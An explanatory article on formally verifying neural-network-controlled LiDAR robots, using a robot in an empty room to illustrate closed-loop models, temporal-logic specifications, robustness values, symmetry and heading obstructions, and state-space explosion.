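# Verifying neural-network-controlled LiDAR robots against temporal specifications

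## What is being verified?

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser beams and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. Many small robots navigate with one, and in some of them a neural network turns the measured distances directly into a motion command. The network's behaviour comes from training, so there is no written rule for an engineer to check. Formal verification aims instead to prove mathematically that the system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers have long used it for critical software, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to apply it to learned robot controllers.

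The proof covers the closed loop formed by the robot, its LiDAR sensor and its neural-network controller. Each command moves the robot, which changes the distances the sensor measures, and the controller uses the new distances to compute the next command. The requirement "never touch a wall" applies to this loop as it runs for minutes or hours.

### A robot in an empty room

As an example, a robot moves in an otherwise empty room 6 m long and 4 m wide. The origin is in a corner, with x along the long side and y along the short one, so the walls are the lines x = 0, x = 6, y = 0 and y = 4. A closed door is set flush in the wall x = 6, centred at (6, 2). The robot must never touch a wall, and it must eventually face the door and keep facing it.

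Three numbers make up the robot's state s = (x, y, θ): its position and its heading θ, counted anticlockwise, with θ = 0 pointing squarely at the door's wall. A command u = (v, ω) consists of a forward speed and a turn rate. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, use this description for the TurtleBot 3, a cheap research robot that can drive at up to 0.22 m/s and turn at up to 2.84 radians per second. If the controller issues a new command every 0.1 s, and the heading stays fixed within each such step, the motion model f is

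x′ = x + 0.1 · v · cos θ,  y′ = y + 0.1 · v · sin θ,  θ′ = θ + 0.1 · ω

where the primes mark the next state. (The real path within a step is a slight curve. At 2 cm per step the difference is tiny, though a strict proof about continuous motion has to account for it.) The model treats the robot as a point, so its body has to enter the requirement as a margin. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, do this for a small LiDAR-steered racing car, which must never come within 0.3 m of a wall.

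The sensor model d(s) gives the scan for each state. A ray mounted at angle α from the heading points in the direction φ = θ + α. If cos φ is positive, the ray would meet the door's wall after (6 − x)/cos φ metres; if cos φ is negative, it would meet the opposite wall after −x/cos φ. For the two long walls, the distance is (4 − y)/sin φ if sin φ is positive and −y/sin φ if it is negative. The reading is the distance to whichever wall the ray meets first. Ivanov and colleagues give the same kind of formula for a hallway, with four cases per ray. Cameras have no such formula, which is why, according to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), several verification projects replace the camera with a substitute model.

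The controller N is a network of ReLU units. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. With two hidden layers the equations are

z₁ = max(0, W₀d + w₀),  z₂ = max(0, W₁z₁ + w₁),  u = W₂z₂ + w₂

where training fixes the weight matrices W and the offsets w. Once it is known which units are "on", everything left is linear, so the network as a whole is piecewise linear. Networks on such robots are small by current standards: the one in Yang and colleagues' study has two layers of 64 units, although its input is the robot's estimated position and heading instead of the raw scan. ROBOTIS's *Machine Learning*, the manufacturer's tutorial for the TurtleBot 3, feeds a network 24 LiDAR readings plus the distance and angle to a goal. The robot there always drives at 0.15 m/s, and the network picks one of five turn rates. *ROVER* (2025), a recent verification study, adapts that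 set-up.

Chaining the pieces gives one function from each state to the next:

g(s) = f(s, N(d(s)))

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls g the closed-loop map. Its controllers take the state directly, so d is not needed. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) covers the full chain but assumes that the LiDAR never rotates, as on a drone that holds its heading. This excludes a robot that has to turn towards a door. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds an error term to the motion, so the next state is a small set of possibilities instead of a single point.

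### One step by hand

Give the robot three rays, pointing left, front and right at 90° to each other, and a toy controller with four ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, left − right),  h₂ = max(0, right − left),  h₃ = max(0, 1 − front),  h₄ = max(0, 0.5 − front)

v = 0.2 − 0.4·h₃ + 0.4·h₄,  ω = 0.2·h₁ − 0.2·h₂

It steers towards the more open side and slows down as the wall ahead gets close.

Suppose the robot stands at (5.4, 1) with a heading of about 36.9°, for which cos θ = 0.8 and sin θ = 0.6. The front ray meets the door's wall, x = 6, after 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 m. The left ray meets y = 4 after 3/0.8 = 3.75 m. The right ray would reach x = 6 after 0.6/0.6 = 1 m and y = 0 after 1/0.8 = 1.25 m, so its reading is the shorter distance, 1 m. The scan, ordered left, front, right, is (3.75, 0.75, 1.00).

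So h₁ = 2.75, h₃ = 0.25 and the other two units are off. The command is v = 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 m/s and ω = 0.55 rad/s. A tenth of a second later, the robot is at (5.408, 1.006) with a heading of 40.0°. It is closer to the wall, but its front reading has risen to 0.77 m because the turn has made the ray slant more. The next commanded speed is therefore slightly higher. Even with four units, it is hard to predict where the robot will be after a few hundred steps.

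### The network alone and the whole loop

The literature distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop verification, which people often confuse. In open-loop verification, one tries to prove that for every scan of a certain kind, the network's command has a certain property. In closed-loop verification, one tries to prove a statement about the runs of g over time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes an annual competition for network verifiers that tests the open-loop kind, for instance whether an image classifier gives the same answer under noise.

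For the toy controller, one network-only rule is that the commanded speed is zero whenever the front reading is 0.5 m or less. It holds for every possible scan because, when front ≤ 0.5, both h₃ and h₄ are active (or exactly zero at the boundary), and v = 0.2 − 0.4(1 − front) + 0.4(0.5 − front) = 0.

If the robot starts at (3, 3), facing the long wall y = 4 head on, the left and right readings are both 3 m, so ω = 0. The front reading starts at 1 m, and each step shrinks its excess over 0.5 m by 4%. The robot creeps towards a spot 0.5 m from the wall and stays there. The rule holds at every moment of this run, but the robot never faces the door.

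That start is rare, since x has to be almost exactly 3, but the room's symmetry causes a more common failure. Rotating any state by half a turn about the room's centre changes (x, y, θ) to (6 − x, 4 − y, θ + 180°) but leaves every ray of the scan the same, because the door is closed and flush with the wall. A controller that receives only the scan issues the same commands from both starts, so if one run ends facing the door, the other ends facing the blank wall opposite. Every such controller fails from at least half of all starts, however well trained it is, and no rule about scans and commands would reveal this. The robot therefore needs another input, and from here on it also receives its heading θ, as if from a compass.

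Trained robots fail in similar ways. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained 780 TurtleBot controllers with seven LiDAR readings each, all with success rates of at least 96% in training. One check, which involves only the network, is that the robot must not choose to drive forward when there is an obstacle ahead and a free side to turn to. Another check looks for robots that turn left, then right, then left again. The first two turns cancel out and return the robot to the same state, so a deterministic network repeats the same commands forever. In one example, adding an obstacle 30° to the robot's left changes the scan enough to break the cycle, and the robot reaches its target.

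The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype compressed its huge rule table into 45 small ReLU networks. Much of the research on it dealt with rules such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, command a turn". Bak and Tran (2022) instead analysed the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They found collisions even under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant response to every command and an intruder that flies straight. In one, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow for the turn to prevent the collision. In another, the turn takes the aircraft back into the intruder's path.

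Network-only rules are still useful because they need no map or motion model, so they can be reused in different rooms. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) use such rules for robots that run on large vision-language models, which are far too big for any current verifier. They route the final decision through a module with two layers of 32 units and check the rules on that module alone. For their indoor robot, the rules concern an 11-ray scan and must hold for any input from the large model. Network-only rules can express little about time, and they can also be too strict. For example, a rule may fail on a scan with 5 m to the left and 5 m to the right, which cannot occur in a room whose diagonal is 7.2 m.

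### What a proof delivers

A proof covers every starting state in a stated set, including those nobody would have thought to test. Bak and Tran compared their verification method with random simulation of encounters between two aircraft. Their method usually found a collision in less than a minute. Random simulation found about 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million encounters when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 per batch when the vertical gap was closing, so most of those batches found none. In 150 million simulations with a closing gap, no collision involved an own aircraft faster than 343 feet per second, while their method found one at 964 feet per second.

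A verifier can return one of three results, which Li and colleagues' tool labels "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". A "falsified" result comes with a counterexample that anyone can replay: a concrete start or input, such as the (3, 3) start above, for which the requirement fails.

A verifier may answer "unknown" because verifiers usually cannot compute exact answers. Ivanov and colleagues point out that for general systems mixing continuous motion with abrupt switches, such as a ray jumping from one wall to the next, the question of which states can occur is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it in every case. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains everything the robot can do and possibly some things it cannot. A very crude one for the toy controller is a disc. The robot's speed never exceeds 0.2 m/s, so after t seconds it is somewhere within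 0.2·t metres of its start. That one fact about the network is enough to prove that a robot starting at the centre of the room, 2 m from the nearest wall, cannot touch anything for the first nine seconds. After fifteen seconds the disc has a radius of 3 m and extends past two walls. The robot may well have turned in time, but the disc does not account for turning, so the answer is "unknown", although a tighter set might settle it.

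A method is sound if it never declares a false property true. Using the disc is sound because it includes everything the robot could do. Nearly all the work in this field is on finding much smaller sets that keep the method sound.

Every such proof assumes that the map is right, that the robot moves as f describes, that the LiDAR returns what d predicts, and that the start lies in the stated set. A physical robot may violate any of these assumptions, but they are at least explicit. Bak and Tran list theirs, and their positive result, safety when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid.

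### Why small changes matter

If similar scans always led to similar commands, checking a fine grid of starts would nearly be enough. Often they do not.

Some of the difficulty comes from the LiDAR scan, because the same small rotation changes some rays' lengths far more than others. When a robot 1 m from a wall rotates by one degree, a ray that met the wall at a right angle lengthens by about 0.15 mm, while one that met it at 12° lengthens from 4.81 m to 5.24 m.

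The network can then amplify the change. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant K, the smallest number for which the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) distinguishes a global K from local ones that hold near a given input, because one global number rarely suits all regions. For a ReLU network the weights give an upper bound on K, and *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) uses such a bound to limit the effect of observation noise. A simple version takes each layer's largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit and multiplies these sums together. For the toy controller's turn rate this gives 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, twice the true value of 0.4. For a network with 24 inputs and two layers of 64 units, all weights of size 0.5, it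 gives 12 × 32 × 32, more than 12,000. The true K is normally far lower because positive and negative weights cancel, but ordinary training does nothing to keep it low. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning tends towards extreme outputs, since it optimises against estimates that contain errors, and that sensor noise then appears as jitter in the robot's motion. A controller that picks from a list of turn rates, like the one in the ROBOTIS tutorial, has no finite K, because the slightest change in input can flip the choice when two options are almost tied.

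The effect of a disturbance depends on both its size and which inputs it changes. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) disturbed the inputs of a simulated four-wheeled robot. The robot wobbled but still reached its goal when the disturbance was spread evenly over all inputs. Concentrating the same amount on the forward direction drove the robot into hazards, and it missed its goal.

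In a closed loop, these effects also accumulate. If g stretches small differences by 5% per step, two starts 1 cm apart can be 1.3 m apart after ten seconds. Ivanov and colleagues saw something similar in some of their racing-car networks, which drove very different paths from almost the same starting point. Those were also the networks their verifier could handle only in tiny pieces, or not at all.

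## What must the robot do, and how is that written as a temporal property?

A proof needs an exact statement, but "never touch a wall, and eventually face the door and keep facing it" leaves open how far off the heading may be, how long the robot may take, and how close to a wall is too close. Requirements written in English often have such gaps. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos et al., 2019) collected 441 mission requirements, nearly all from development tools that practitioners use, and found most of them ambiguous. For example, "Visit the kitchen and the office" may or may not mean in that order. Temporal logic removes the ambiguity because each formula is either true or false of any given run.

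### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from atomic propositions, statements that are true or false in each state. The robot in the room needs only a few:

- clear: the robot is at least 0.3 m from every wall, so x, 6 − x, y and 4 − y are all at least 0.3
- facing: its heading is within 5° of θ = 0
- atA and atB: it is within 0.5 m of a marked point A or B

These properties describe the robot's state rather than its scan, which can overstate the distance to a wall. When the three-ray robot was at (5.4, 1), no ray pointed squarely at the door's wall, so its smallest reading was 0.75 m even though it was 0.6 m from that wall.

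A run is an infinite sequence of states, here one every 0.1 s. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give this grammar for LTL:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | X φ | φ₁ U φ₂

Here p is any atomic proposition, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The other two operators concern time:

- X φ ("next") holds at step k if φ holds at step k + 1.
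- φ₁ U φ₂ ("until") holds at step k if φ₂ holds at some step j ≥ k and φ₁ holds at every step from k to j − 1.

Most practical formulas use two abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, which means φ holds now or at some later step. G φ ("always") stands for ¬F¬φ, which means φ holds now and at every later step. A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the run's first step, and the closed loop satisfies it if every run from the stated initial states does.

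The order of nested operators matters. GF facing means the robot faces the door again and again, forever. FG facing means that from some moment on, it always faces the door. A robot that keeps spinning on the spot satisfies F facing and GF facing but not FG facing, so "eventually face the door and keep facing it" must be written as FG facing.

The task of visiting A and then B can be written as F(atA ∧ F atB). Menghi and colleagues point out that a formula of this form also accepts a robot that goes to B, then A, then B again. Adding (¬atB) U atA rules this out.

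Experts make these mistakes too. One example in Tumova and colleagues' tutorial is meant to keep a robot off an epoxy floor, but it contains ¬G epoxy, which only rules out standing on the epoxy forever. The correct formula is G ¬epoxy. In the survey by Manganaris and colleagues, a rule against entering a busy conference room is missing a pair of brackets. By the usual reading, the rule then applies only if the room stays busy forever. A verifier can prove the wrong formula, so mistakes like these can go unnoticed.

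Menghi and colleagues' catalogue of 22 templates covered 1,154 of the 1,251 formulas they gathered. Software can also translate English directly into temporal logic, but not yet reliably. The translator in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) scored 79% on 452 held-out examples.

The meaning of the "next" operator, X, depends on when a new step begins. At ten steps a second, G(kitchen → X hall) requires the robot to be in the hall 0.1 s after every moment in the kitchen, which is unreasonable. Tumova and colleagues instead start a new step only when some proposition changes, so X refers to the next region the robot enters. F, G and U mean the same under both conventions, provided the sampling misses no change.

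### Adding numbers and deadlines

Signal temporal logic (STL) differs from LTL in two ways. Each proposition becomes a comparison μ(s) ≥ 0, where μ is a real-valued function of the state. For the walls, this function is

c(s) = min(x, 6 − x, y, 4 − y) − 0.3

Each temporal operator also has a time interval, written as a subscript and counted from the current moment. For example, G₀₋₃₀ φ means that φ holds throughout the next 30 s, and F₀₋₂₀ φ means that φ holds at some moment in the next 20 s. STL has no "next" operator because it treats time as continuous.

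The table gives the robot's requirements in both logics. The time limits are only examples.

| Requirement | LTL | Kind | With time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 0.3 m from walls | G clear | safety | G₀₋₃₀ clear |
| Reach place A | F atA | liveness | F₀₋₆₀ atA |
| Reach the goal orientation | F facing | liveness | F₀₋₂₀ facing |
| Reach it and hold it | FG facing | liveness | F₀₋₂₀ G₀₋₅ facing |
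| Visit A, then B | F(atA ∧ F atB) ∧ (¬atB U atA) | both | F₀₋₆₀(atA ∧ F₀₋₆₀ atB) ∧ (¬atB U₀₋₆₀ atA) |
| Turn to the door when the bell rings | G(bell → F facing) | liveness | G₀₋₃₀₀(bell → F₀₋₂₀ facing) |

A finite run can refute a safety property, for example by containing a single state 0.29 m from a wall. No finite run can refute a liveness property, because a robot that has faced the wrong way for an hour might still turn round. Showing that it never will requires an argument about the rest of the run, for instance that a deterministic loop has returned to an earlier state. The ordering requirement combines safety and liveness. Arriving at B first refutes it, but no finite run shows that the robot will never reach B. The bell formula is also true of any run in which nobody rings the bell, so a test of it should include runs in which someone does.

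With time limits, a finite run can refute the formula in any row. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for how long that run has to be. A proposition alone needs no time, "and" and "or" need the longer of the times required by their two parts, and each timed operator adds the end of its interval. The bell formula therefore needs 300 + 20 = 320 s, or 3,200 steps. Without time limits, no number of steps is enough, and the proof needs something else, such as a set of states that the robot cannot leave.

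### One requirement in full

The requirement "for 30 s stay at least 0.3 m from every wall, and within 20 s reach a heading within 5° of the goal and hold it for 5 s" becomes

φ = G₀₋₃₀ (c ≥ 0) ∧ F₀₋₂₀ G₀₋₅ (h ≥ 0), with h(s) = 5° − |e|

where e is the angle between the robot's heading and the goal heading. The second half is easiest to read from the inside out. G₀₋₅ (h ≥ 0) is true at a moment from which the robot faces the door for 5 s, and F₀₋₂₀ means that such a moment comes within the first 20 s. The two halves need 30 s and 25 s, so a run of 30 s, or 300 steps, decides the formula.

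Under this formula, the 5 s hold may end as late as second 25. If the whole hold has to fit into the first 20 s, the formula needs F₀₋₁₅ instead. The robot may also turn away after the 5 s, since the English sentence doesn't forbid it. If it must still be facing the door at the end, one can add G₂₀₋₃₀ (h ≥ 0).

The robot can also get slightly closer to a wall between samples than it is at either sample. At 0.22 m/s, a TurtleBot covers 2.2 cm per step, so between two samples it can get at most 1.1 cm closer to a wall than it was at the nearer sample. Requiring a distance of at least 0.32 m at every sample therefore guarantees at least 0.3 m throughout.

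### The robustness value of a run

STL also assigns each run a number, the robustness value ρ. For a comparison μ(s) ≥ 0, ρ is μ(s). "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the smallest value in its interval and F the largest. For φ₁ U φ₂, each time t in the interval is assigned the smaller of φ₂'s value at t and φ₁'s lowest value before t, and ρ is the largest of these. The run satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative.

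Suppose the robot starts at (2, 2.6) with a heading of 80°, so it faces the long wall y = 4 almost directly. It drives at 0.1 m/s and curves to the right. To keep the arithmetic short, the table has one sample every 5 s, although a real check would use all 301 states.

| Time (s) | Nearest wall (m) | c (m) | Heading | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 80° | −75° |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 50° | −45° |
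| 10 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 20° | −15° |
| 15 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 4° | 1° |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 358° | 3° |
| 25 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 359° | 4° |
| 30 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 1° | 4° |

The smallest c for the walls is 0.25 m. A 5 s hold of the heading covers two neighbouring samples, so its value is the smaller of the two. Holds that begin at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 s have the values −75°, −45°, −15°, 1° and 3°. The value of F is the largest of these, 3°.

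The "and" now takes the smaller of 0.25 m and 3°, but which is smaller depends on the units. In metres and degrees, ρ is 0.25, and the robot seems closer to violating the wall limit. In centimetres and degrees, ρ is 3, and the robot seems closer to violating the heading limit. In metres and radians, ρ is 0.052, which again comes from the heading. ρ is positive in any of these units, so the run satisfies φ regardless, but the size of ρ is arbitrary.

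The usual fix is to divide each margin by a reference value before taking the minimum. With the tolerances themselves, 0.3 m and 5°, as reference values, the margins become 0.83 and 0.6, so ρ = 0.6. The run would therefore still satisfy φ if every wall distance were off by less than 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 m and every heading by less than 0.6 × 5° = 3°. Other reference values, such as the expected sensor errors, could also be used.

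Scaling matters most for tools that search for failures by gradually lowering ρ. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. In their example, a car must go faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine runs above 4,000 rpm, and the engine-speed margin, which is in the thousands, can mask the car-speed margin. For the robot, missing the heading by 1° would give −1 in unscaled metres and degrees, while driving right up to a wall would give only −0.3. A search would then favour heading errors and miss collisions. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini's algorithm avoids combining the two margins by working on one half of the formula at a time, and it learns from its progress which half to try next.

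This kind of robustness value does not reflect timing. A robot that first faces the door after 2 s scores no better than one that takes 20 s, though other versions measure the margin in time.

ReLU networks can also compute minimums and maximums, because min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b). Hashemi and colleagues use an identity of this kind to turn the calculation of ρ into a ReLU network, which they attach to a network that computes the run. Proving that the formula holds then means proving that one output is positive for every starting state.

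### Angles that wrap around

Headings of 359° and 1° are 2° apart, but plain subtraction gives 358°. In the run above, the heading of 358° at 20 s would have given h = −353°, and a good run would have failed. The standard remedy is the two-argument arctangent,

e = atan2(sin(θ − θ*), cos(θ − θ*))

where θ* is the goal heading. The result always lies between −180° and 180°. Another option is to require cos(θ − θ*) ≥ cos 5° ≈ 0.996, which never jumps, although the margin is then no longer in degrees.

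The controller's input must also be chosen carefully. A compass reading from 0° to 360° jumps at θ = 0, where the robot should hold still, so it is better to give the network cos θ and sin θ. A gyroscope that adds up all turns reads 720° after two full turns to the left, and a controller that steers the reading to zero will turn the robot twice to the right, back to the heading it already had. Bhat and Bernstein (2000) call this unwinding in *A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion*. Reducing the angle to the range from −180° to 180° prevents unwinding, but then the input jumps when the robot faces directly away from the goal.

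### Two starts with the same scan

Because of the empty room's half-turn symmetry, a controller that receives only the current scan cannot keep the robot facing the door from every start. If T stands for the half-turn, the argument comes down to two equations:

d(T(s)) = d(s) and f(T(s), u) = T(f(s, u))

The second equation holds because adding 180° to the heading flips the signs of cos θ and sin θ, so the same command moves the robot in the opposite direction. Together, the two equations give g(T(s)) = T(g(s)). The headings of two robots that start at s and T(s) therefore always differ by 180°, so at most one of them can satisfy FG facing or G₂₀₋₃₀ facing. In a square room, each start would have three such counterparts instead of one.

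φ is weak enough, though, that a scan-only robot can satisfy it without any information about which wall has the door. Suppose the robot stays in place and turns left forever. A full 360° scan determines its heading up to a half-turn, so the controller can slow to 1.8° per second whenever the robot points within 5° of squarely at either short wall, and turn faster in between. Each slow pass covers 10° and lasts about 5.6 s, which counts as a hold. If the fast part of each half-turn takes 4 s, the worst case is a robot that starts with just under 5 s left of its slow pass at the door. Its next pass there begins after about 5 + 4 + 5.6 + 4 = 18.6 s, which is before the deadline, so the robot satisfies φ from every start that is clear of the walls. Adding G₂₀₋₃₀ (h ≥ 0) rules this robot out.

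Storing past scans does not help, because both twins have stored the same scans. Choosing commands at random does not help either, because the twins have the same probability of choosing each command, so their probabilities of ending up facing the door add up to at most 1.

Research on robot localisation deals with the same ambiguity. *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (2026) formulates the general problem of finding every pose that would produce a given set of distance readings. In an empty rectangular room, there are always at least two such poses. Adding landmarks is one way to tell them apart. In *Act, Perceive, and Plan in Belief Space for Robot Localization* (2020), a robot with a laser scanner and a camera worked out its position in a kitchen and a hallway by recognising objects such as potted plants and fire extinguishers.

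### A circle of headings

A compass breaks the symmetry, but the robot can still get stuck at some heading. Suppose it stands still and its turn rate ω depends continuously on its heading. When it faces just left of the goal, it has to turn right, so ω is negative, and when it faces just right of the goal, it has to turn left, so ω is positive. Between these two headings, ω also changes sign along the long way round the circle, so it must be zero somewhere on that path. A robot that starts at that heading never turns. For the simple rule ω = −0.5 sin θ (in radians per second), this happens at θ = 180°, when the robot faces directly away from the door.

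Bhat and Bernstein prove a much more general version. For any mechanical system with a rotating part, no continuous feedback can both make a resting orientation stable (motions that start near it stay near it) and make the system converge to it from every starting state. The theorem still applies if the controller also uses the robot's speed or has a continuous memory.

Driving around does not help either. Imagine robots starting at the same position, one for every possible heading, so that their headings go once round the circle. In an empty rectangular room the scan changes continuously with the pose, and a ReLU network is continuous, so each step turns neighbouring robots by nearly equal amounts. The headings may bunch up or spread out, but no gap can open in the circle. As long as no robot hits a wall, the headings still cover the whole circle at 20 s, after 200 steps, so some robot is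 then facing directly away from the door. Therefore no continuous controller satisfies G₂₀₋₃₀ facing from every start.

Without a deadline, a robot can satisfy FG facing even if the goal is unstable. In one of Bhat and Bernstein's examples, the heading θ changes at the rate sin²(θ/2), which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. The robot always turns left and reaches the goal from every start, so FG facing holds. But a slight nudge past the goal sends the robot round the whole circle again. The smaller the nudge, the longer this takes, so no deadline covers every start.

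For ω = −0.5 sin θ, the robot fails to come within 5° of the goal in 20 s only if it starts within about 0.12° of facing directly away from the goal. These starts make up about one heading in 1,500, so a test of 1,000 random headings would miss them about half the time. But a sound verifier that has to cover every heading can never return "verified".

With sensor noise, the problem can spread beyond a single heading. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a network to move a point around a circle of radius 1 to a goal. The network learned to move the point clockwise from one half and anticlockwise from the other. They then added noise of up to 0.1, or about 6°, to the measured coordinates. When the point started opposite the goal, it stayed stuck near there because the noise kept changing which half it appeared to be in. It still reached the goal from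 two starts further from that spot.

### Ways around both problems

Most remedies solve only one of the two problems:

| Remedy | Half-turn symmetry | Circle of headings |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark | solves it | no help |
| Compass or angle to the goal | solves it | no help |
| Memory | no help if it holds only scans and commands | solves it if it can switch abruptly |
| Restricted starts | solve it if they include no twins | solve it if they leave out headings near the bad one |
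| Discontinuous controller | no help | solves it, but noise can undo this |
| Random turning | no help | solves it with probability 1, without a deadline |

On the circle, the memory can be a single bit that stores "turn left" or "turn right". The robot keeps its current direction until its heading is well past the opposite point, say by 20°, so sensor errors smaller than that margin cannot make it switch back and forth. De Priester and colleagues train one network for each direction, with overlapping regions, and switch between them in this way, which makes the controller robust to noise of the size they design for.

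A controller that picks from a fixed list of turn rates is discontinuous, so the theorem does not apply to it. Such a controller can still get stuck near the switching point when the readings are noisy, and some fall into left–right loops even without noise. In *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds*, Elamvazhuthi (2026) deliberately adds random motion that grows with the distance from the goal and vanishes at it, and proves that the system then reaches the goal from every start with probability 1. Because the robot's motion is random, its requirement has to be stated in terms of probabilities.

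Restricting the starting orientations is often the simplest choice for a proof. In *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026) prove that if a trained, step-by-step controller for pure rotation makes the goal orientation stable, it also has a second resting orientation. Their method covers only starts up to 157.5° from the goal, a limit they chose so that no single step can reach 180°, where their coordinates for the heading fail. For each of 11 trained controllers for rotation in a plane, they verified a region of starts from which the heading converges to the goal. One controller had its second resting heading within the 157.5° range, so its region had to be smaller.

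The robot in the room can meet the stricter requirement if it has a compass and its starting headings exclude those within 10° of directly away from the goal. With ω = −0.5 sin θ and no forward motion, it turns to within 5° of the goal within about 11 s from every allowed start, and stays there.

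## Why does the state space become so large?

The robot can be in infinitely many states, and the most direct way to cover them all is to divide them into finitely many cells. In the 6 m by 4 m room, squares 5 cm wide give 120 × 80 = 9,600 positions. Dividing the heading into 5° steps multiplies this by 72, giving 691,200 cells, which is a small number for a computer. If the robot takes time to change speed, its current speed and turn rate also affect its future motion, so the state must include them. With 20 levels for each, there are 276,480,000 cells. Halving the cell width in all five dimensions multiplies that by 2⁵ = 32, to about 8.8 billion.

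The LiDAR scan appears to add far more states. If each of 24 rays can report any of 10 distance levels, there are 10²⁴ possible scans. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 32 million years to check them all.

### Scans with and without a map

With a map, hardly any of those scans can occur, because x, y and θ determine the whole scan. As these three numbers vary, the scan moves over a three-dimensional surface inside a 24-dimensional space, much as a sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room.

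This surface fills very little of the space, as a rough count shows. Ten levels have nine boundaries between them, so 24 rays have 216. Each boundary is a surface in the space of states, such as the states where the front ray reads exactly 2 m. If these surfaces were flat, they would cut the three-dimensional state space into at most about 1.7 million pieces. They are curved, so the number of different scans may well be higher, but it is still far below 10²⁴.

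Without a map, a verifier cannot determine which scans are possible, so it has to treat the 24 readings as free variables. This allows scans that are impossible in this room, such as one that reads 5 m to both the left and the right. It also allows sequences that are impossible in any room, such as scans that change completely while the robot and everything around it stay still. Over 300 steps, the free variables allow 10⁷²⁰⁰ sequences of scans.

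A property that holds for all these sequences holds in every room, but no useful robot satisfies "never touch a wall" for all of them. If the controller drives forward on even one scan, the verifier has to allow that scan to occur when the robot is right in front of a wall.

### Rays that may hit different walls

Even with a map, the sensor model has a different formula for each wall. When the three-ray robot stood at (5.4, 1) with a heading of 36.9°, its right ray hit the door's wall. Turning right by 5.9° would have moved that ray past the corner at (6, 0) and onto the wall y = 0. If the heading is known only to within 6°, the verifier has to use both formulas.

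If k rays are uncertain in this way and the verifier treats each ray separately, there are 2ᵏ cases. Ivanov and colleagues say this is why verifying their racing car becomes exponentially harder with more rays. Their tool could handle only about 40 of the sensor's 1,081 rays.

Geometry rules out most of these cases. In an empty rectangular room, the wall that each ray hits depends only on where the four corners lie among the rays. Each corner falls into one of the 24 gaps between neighbouring rays, so there are at most 24⁴ = 331,776 patterns. If each ray could hit any wall independently, there would be 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion. Similarly, k uncertain rays around one corner give only k + 1 cases. Furniture adds corners and therefore cases, but the growth can still be moderate. Sun and colleagues write that their number of regions grows exponentially with the number of rays and corners, yet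 the counts they report grow roughly with the square of the number of rays.

### ReLU units that may be on or off

Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. The toy controller has four units, which would give 16 patterns. However, h₁ and h₂ cannot both be on, because the left reading cannot be both longer and shorter than the right one, and h₄ cannot be on unless h₃ is. That leaves nine patterns, three of which require the left and right readings to be exactly equal.

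Two layers of 64 units have 2¹²⁸ on/off patterns, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A map greatly reduces this number too. Suppose the heading is fixed and the robot stays in a region where each ray keeps hitting the same wall. The readings then change linearly with x and y, so each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line across the floor. These 64 lines cut the floor into at most 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081 pieces. Within each piece, the second layer's units also switch along straight lines, so there are at most 2,081² patterns in total, about 4.3 million. The actual number can be much lower. In one region, Sun and colleagues found only 11 possible patterns for 32 units.

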